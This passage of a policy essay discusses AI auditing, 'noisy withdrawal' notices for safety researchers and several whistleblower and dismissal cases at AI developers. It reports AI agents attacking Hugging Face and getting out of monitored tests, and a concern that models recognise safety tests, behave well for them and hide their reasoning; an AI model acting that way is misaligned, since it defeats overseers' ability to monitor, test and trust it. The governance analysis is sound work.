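Individual evaluators also need protection, since SB 53 does not cover them. They could face retaliation from the developer or from their own employer, which may want to keep its access. Charnock and colleagues propose that the agreement include a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and confidentiality terms that allow evaluators to report serious risks to the authorities.

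Evaluators and a staff duty to report could support each other. Every quarter, an evaluator could read a random sample of the reports that Pellam's safety officer had closed and check whether the answers were adequate. Employees would not have to approach the evaluator, and an officer who dismissed good reports would risk being found out. This would also produce an outside count of how many reports people made and what became of them, which lawyers' reporting has never had.

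### An oversight board for AI auditors

Someone would still have to check the evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It would be a nonprofit whose standards would need final government approval. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, whereas safety staff have no licence to lose. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* also calls for an oversight body.

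Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators set up the accreditation scheme, with different levels and specialisms. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

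They would also grade each audit from 1 to 4 by how much confidence it justifies. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and the authors say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The public could tell from the grades that a six-week visit to selected systems gives less assurance than a year of employee-like access.

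Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. They know the practical problems and are asking for such a body to oversee their own field, but they would also gain if the law made audits compulsory and their organisations were among the few that qualified. A board made up of such people would start with the same familiarity problem as the PCAOB.

In 2002 auditors already had detailed standards for checking accounts, and the PCAOB could inspect whether firms followed them. An AI oversight body would have to help write the standards while judging people by them. It would also need to see evaluators' working files, which contain the secrets developers are least willing to share, so its inspectors would need strict security rules. Illinois will require large developers to commission yearly audits from 2028, but so far nobody has the job of inspecting the auditors they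 hire.

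## Taking a safety concern outside an AI company

Suppose that Pellam's safety officer and its independent directors have both refused to publish the missing biology test. The tester could make a "noisy withdrawal" by resigning, telling a regulator that she left over safety, and disowning the report she helped write. The SEC proposed two versions of this procedure for lawyers and adopted neither, but a legislature could adapt either one to safety staff.

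### The researcher's notice and the company's announcement

In the SEC's proposal of November 2002, the departing professional contacts the regulator. A safety researcher would take three steps:

1. Stop working for the developer.
2. Within one business day, send the regulator a notice that she has left for "safety considerations", a fixed phrase that discloses no facts.
3. Name the published safety report, or the part of it, that she helped to write and no longer stands behind.

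The developer would have to pass the same phrase on to whoever took over her work.

The notice should be compulsory only when the directors have refused to correct a statement that the researcher helped to write and believes to be misleading. Pellam's tester is in that position. The researcher who fears the training run could send a notice but would not have to, because the directors are allowed to accept a danger that breaks no rule, and her duty to report ends when they do.

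Disowning a document hurts a company only if someone needs the signer's name on it. The bank in the lawyers' example had relied on the lawyer's letter. No customer or regulator relies on a particular researcher's signature, and a developer can ask somebody else to finish the report. For disowning a report to matter, the law would have to require named signers and make the report lapse when one of them disowned it, until another qualified person who had seen the notice signed instead. Pellam could probably find such a person, but they would be signing a sentence that a colleague had resigned over.

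Under the alternative the SEC proposed in January 2003, the company would disclose a lawyer's withdrawal. Applied to AI, a researcher would tell the developer in writing why she was leaving, and the developer would have two business days to announce her departure and the circumstances. If it didn't, she could go to the regulator. She would not have to decide which details were safe to publish, but the developer would write the only public account of the dispute. The rule for auditors addresses this by requiring a former auditor to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's explanation. A departing researcher could have a similar right of reply.

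### Which regulator could receive a notice

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, so a notice would have to go to a body with other work to do.

| Possible recipient | Why it might suit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Enforces SB 53's ban on false safety statements, and SB 53 protects employees who report to it | Is suing OpenAI, so a notice could look like help for one side |
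| California's Office of Emergency Services | Already receives developers' incident reports | SB 53 does not protect employees who report to it, and it does not enforce the act |
| European AI Office | Receives incident reports and has an online tool for staff | EU protection against retaliation generally does not reach staff in San Francisco |
| SEC | Has received auditors' reports since 1995 | Acts for investors, while most victims of a dangerous model would be other people |

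The attorney general is the best of these for a notice about a misleading report, because that office can penalise the company for the report. The office also seems to need help getting evidence. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office. An investigator who knew which report a researcher had disowned would know what to ask for and whom to interview.

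SB 53 protects an employee who discloses information that she reasonably believes shows a danger or a violation. A notice that deliberately leaves out that information might not qualify, so the act would need one amendment, to protect the notice itself.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Outsiders learned little more from this than they would have from a fixed phrase such as "safety considerations".

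They learned more from Jan Leike, who resigned the next month as co-lead of the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He said the team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Journalists and regulators can check a promise that includes a number. OpenAI closed the team within days. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom the company had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information.

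OpenAI's exit terms could have kept much of this quiet, but Kokotajlo refused to sign them and the company promised to drop them. A lawyer makes a noisy withdrawal when leaving, which is also when OpenAI was asking staff to stay silent.

Kokotajlo also signed the June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes its aim as letting researchers raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

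1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold earned pay because of it.
2. To give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

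The fourth request goes further than a noisy withdrawal because it covers disclosure of the facts themselves. But as in the SEC's proposals, disclosure comes only after internal reporting has failed.

That summer, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI, and five lawmakers led by Senator Brian Schatz asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, about agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. California later turned part of the second request into law with SB 53's anonymous channel, which leads only to the company's own officers and directors. No state has adopted the fourth request. A law on noisy withdrawal would also have to cancel any conflicting promise of silence, because SB 53 still lets a company buy a promise not to criticise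 it in public.

### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026, days after METR published its report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. That belief was already public. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Outsiders learned from Coxon's resignation that somebody inside took the risk seriously enough to leave over it.

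His warning still spread widely and reached lawmakers, and Amodei and Altman soon endorsed the idea of "pacing" the most advanced research. The blogger thezvi calls the resignation a tipping point, but Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the attack and METR's report, which had prompted him to act. Staff at several developers had also signed a letter over the summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

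Coxon would probably not have qualified to send a notice under either SEC design. The event that prompted him happened at another company, and his warning concerned the whole industry rather than a misleading document that Anthropic's directors had refused to correct. The departure with the greatest public effect would therefore probably fall outside the scheme, which is a good reason not to let a formal notice replace the freedom to speak.

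David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI safety reports before he resigned, is a much closer match. Those reports included the one for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most advanced public model. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from other industries. He also wanted new science, before companies build much more capable systems, to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is checking. He worried, among other things, that a model may recognise a safety test, behave well for it and act differently in real use.

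That worry matters for safety reports because it means a report could describe the tests accurately and still mislead readers about the model. But Robinson's main complaint was about the company's culture. People who relied on the Astra report learned that its lead author thought OpenAI careless, but not which of the report's conclusions, if any, he would take back.

A duty to disown misleading reports would have made him say which reports, if any, were misleading. He might well have had none to disown. Thezvi thinks the Astra report was full of alarming findings for anyone who read it carefully, and a researcher can consider a company reckless and still consider its published report honest.

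The resignation did start a discussion inside the field. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the central criticism substantial and correct, and said that safety practices which had worked a year earlier were no longer enough. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from the results. Another OpenAI employee replied that the practice had been a great success.

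### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The dispute grew out of an argument about whether people can follow an AI model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators used this record to find out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a paper on why developers should preserve this written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time, wrote a plan for developers to avoid such designs, and Balesni and some OpenAI colleagues wrote a similar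 one. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Greenblatt was also helping METR with the Hugging Face investigation, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. Korbak has said he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see its intellectual property.

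On 1 September the news site *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed these events from interviews with the researchers and statements from OpenAI.

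The three describe different explanations:

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything | As for Korbak |
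| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers published their letter to the company's board and safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying that board members and top executives had known about their outside contacts. They denied being the source for *The Information*, and Greenblatt denies it too. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning visible, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

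OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with these recommendations and had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, which it did not describe.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers together after an investigation, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, and that researchers used Signal without the company's approval. They disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information and why the company acted. In a post on X, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability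 to see what agents think.

Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point to the timing. OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which promised outside evaluation, two days before the dismissals. Koch, Turner and Scorah support whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

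In OpenAI's favor, *The Information* had published a story about one of the company's closest secrets, so the inquiry had a real basis, and different people can break an information policy in different ways. OpenAI could also have sincerely suspected a leak even while treating contacts it had itself assigned as evidence of one. The disappearing messages make this harder to settle, because they might have cleared the researchers as easily as incriminated them. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI's reason was real, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check.

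On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what information the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to answer by 13 November and to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

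KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers had feared OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI nevertheless included METR among the four assessors it announced on 16 November. But the terms for another of them, Apollo Research, restrict which employees can speak to Apollo's staff without OpenAI's knowledge, so conversations like the ones that got the researchers into trouble are now harder to have.

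The SEC's January 2003 alternative would have applied here if the researchers had first reported a problem up the ladder and believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for it. They would have told the company so, and the company would have had to publish their claim. The researchers managed to publish it themselves, but they had no written reason from OpenAI. A rule like the one for departing auditors would help more with that, because the company would have to file its reason within a few days and each researcher could answer it. OpenAI could still have written "mishandled sensitive information", so the rule would have to require enough detail for a regulator to check the accusation in confidence.

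### Leaks of secrets and dangerous details

A company has good reason to worry about what its staff tell outsiders. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven, but using whistleblowing rules as cover for spying or selling secrets to a rival could do serious harm.

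The main advantage of a notice with fixed wording is that it contains no secrets. The notice would also spare researchers from choosing their own channels. If a departing employee sends a standard form to one named office, nobody has to argue later about the use of the messaging app Signal or what a deleted message contained.

The disowned report is a harder problem. If Pellam's tester publicly disowned the biology chapter, she would be telling anyone who wanted a weapon that the model might be more useful than Pellam had claimed. The regulator should therefore learn which chapter she disowns, while the public learns only that a signer has withdrawn from the report. The regulator could publish the details once the company had fixed the safeguard or taken the model down.

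Confidentiality would also matter when staff report weaknesses in a company's own security, which they have sometimes been right about long before anything changed. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report that employees told OpenAI's managers and board, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that too many people could see technical details of projects unrelated to their work. Some of them concluded that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores. A confidential warning to a regulator in 2023 might have led OpenAI to do the security work sooner, without telling foreign spies where to look as a public warning would have.

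### Losing the people who object

Resignation also deprives the company of the people most willing to argue with it. Suppose that three persistent researchers report 15 of the 50 real problems that Pellam's staff raise each year. If the officer fixes four out of five reported problems, those three researchers' reports lead to 12 fixes a year. If all three resign over one unresolved dispute, their notices have to do more good than the 12 fixes that Pellam will miss each year until it finds people like them.

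OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests how quickly a group can lose its staff. By May 2024, only three of the ten technical contributors to one of its December 2023 announcements were still at the company. Robinson will have to read OpenAI's next safety report as a member of the public.

Wiblin argues that the threat of leaving gives weight to objections raised inside a company, because AI companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. That would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. His argument is plausible while researchers are scarce. It also means that the threat works best at companies that care about their reputation among researchers, and worst at a company that would be glad to see its critics go.

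### What a notice tells outsiders

Robinson opened his essay by admitting that resigning in protest from an AI company had become something of a cliché. If the resignations continue, each will attract less attention, and a company can wait for the news to pass.

A formal notice would help outsiders distinguish resignations over a safety concern from other departures. Suppose that the large developers together lose 90 safety staff in a year, and that six of them leave after directors have refused to correct a misleading report. Today outsiders see 90 people changing jobs and hear from the few who write essays. Under the rule they would also see six notices. The number has to stay small, because if anyone who thought the industry was moving too fast could send the same form, the regulator might receive 50 and treat them as routine. The main filter would be the requirement that researchers go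 to the directors first.

Even then, the public would learn almost nothing about the danger from a bare notice. The SEC expected each lawyer's notice to prompt an immediate inquiry, and it had enforcement staff who could read accounts. A notice to a state attorney general would be much less useful if the office had nobody who could judge a biology test, or if the developer could answer a subpoena with blog posts. A legislature that wanted researchers to send notices would therefore have to pay for technical staff to receive them and give those staff the right to see the disputed report and its evidence, including results the company had left out.

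Investors and journalists would see the company's announcement at once and might take it as proof that a model was dangerous, although the researcher could be wrong and the directors right. Her right of reply would not help, since she would be repeating her side. A short confidential period for the regulator to look at the matter before anyone published would protect the company from a false alarm, but it would also delay the public warning if the researcher was right.

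### Stopping the work and keeping the job

Neither SEC design would have required in-house lawyers to resign. They would have disowned the filing or stopped work on the matter, and kept their jobs. Safety researchers are also employees and have as much to lose. A researcher with $1 million in unvested shares would forfeit them all by resigning, so a rule that required resignation would produce very few notices. Under the in-house version, she could keep her job and her shares.

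For safety staff, however, "stopping work" can remove a safeguard. A lawyer who stops drafting a dishonest filing deprives the company only of help with the dishonesty, but an engineer who stops repairing a monitoring system leaves the company less protected. The rule would therefore let people stop building a system or vouching for it, but not stop monitoring it. At Pellam, the engineer who found the gap in monitoring should keep working to close it. The tester should refuse to sign the report but continue testing. The researcher who fears the training run should be free to stop preparing it, while still checking whether the agents have learned to hide what they do.

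A refusal of this kind has more effect the harder the researcher is to replace. If ten people at Pellam can prepare the run, one refusal may delay it by an afternoon, but if only two can, the run may stop. Managers might also move her to a quiet project with no cut in pay, which a ban on dismissal would not prevent. She would need to keep her access to the disputed project's test results until the regulator had finished with her notice. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all stayed and argued from inside but lost their jobs, so the in-house version would need the stronger protections for staff before it could offer much.

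The letter from the House Democrats describes a case that might have suited it. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had asked OpenAI about the attack earlier in the summer, and OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its reply of 31 August. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the events, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

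On that account, two people reported up the ladder and got an answer that no careful lawyer would have accepted. Under the in-house version, they would have gone next to the independent directors. If the directors had also refused, and the company had told the public that it monitored its tests, either person who had helped write that statement would have had to disown it to a regulator. This would have happened while they were still working on the problem, weeks or months before the agents got out.
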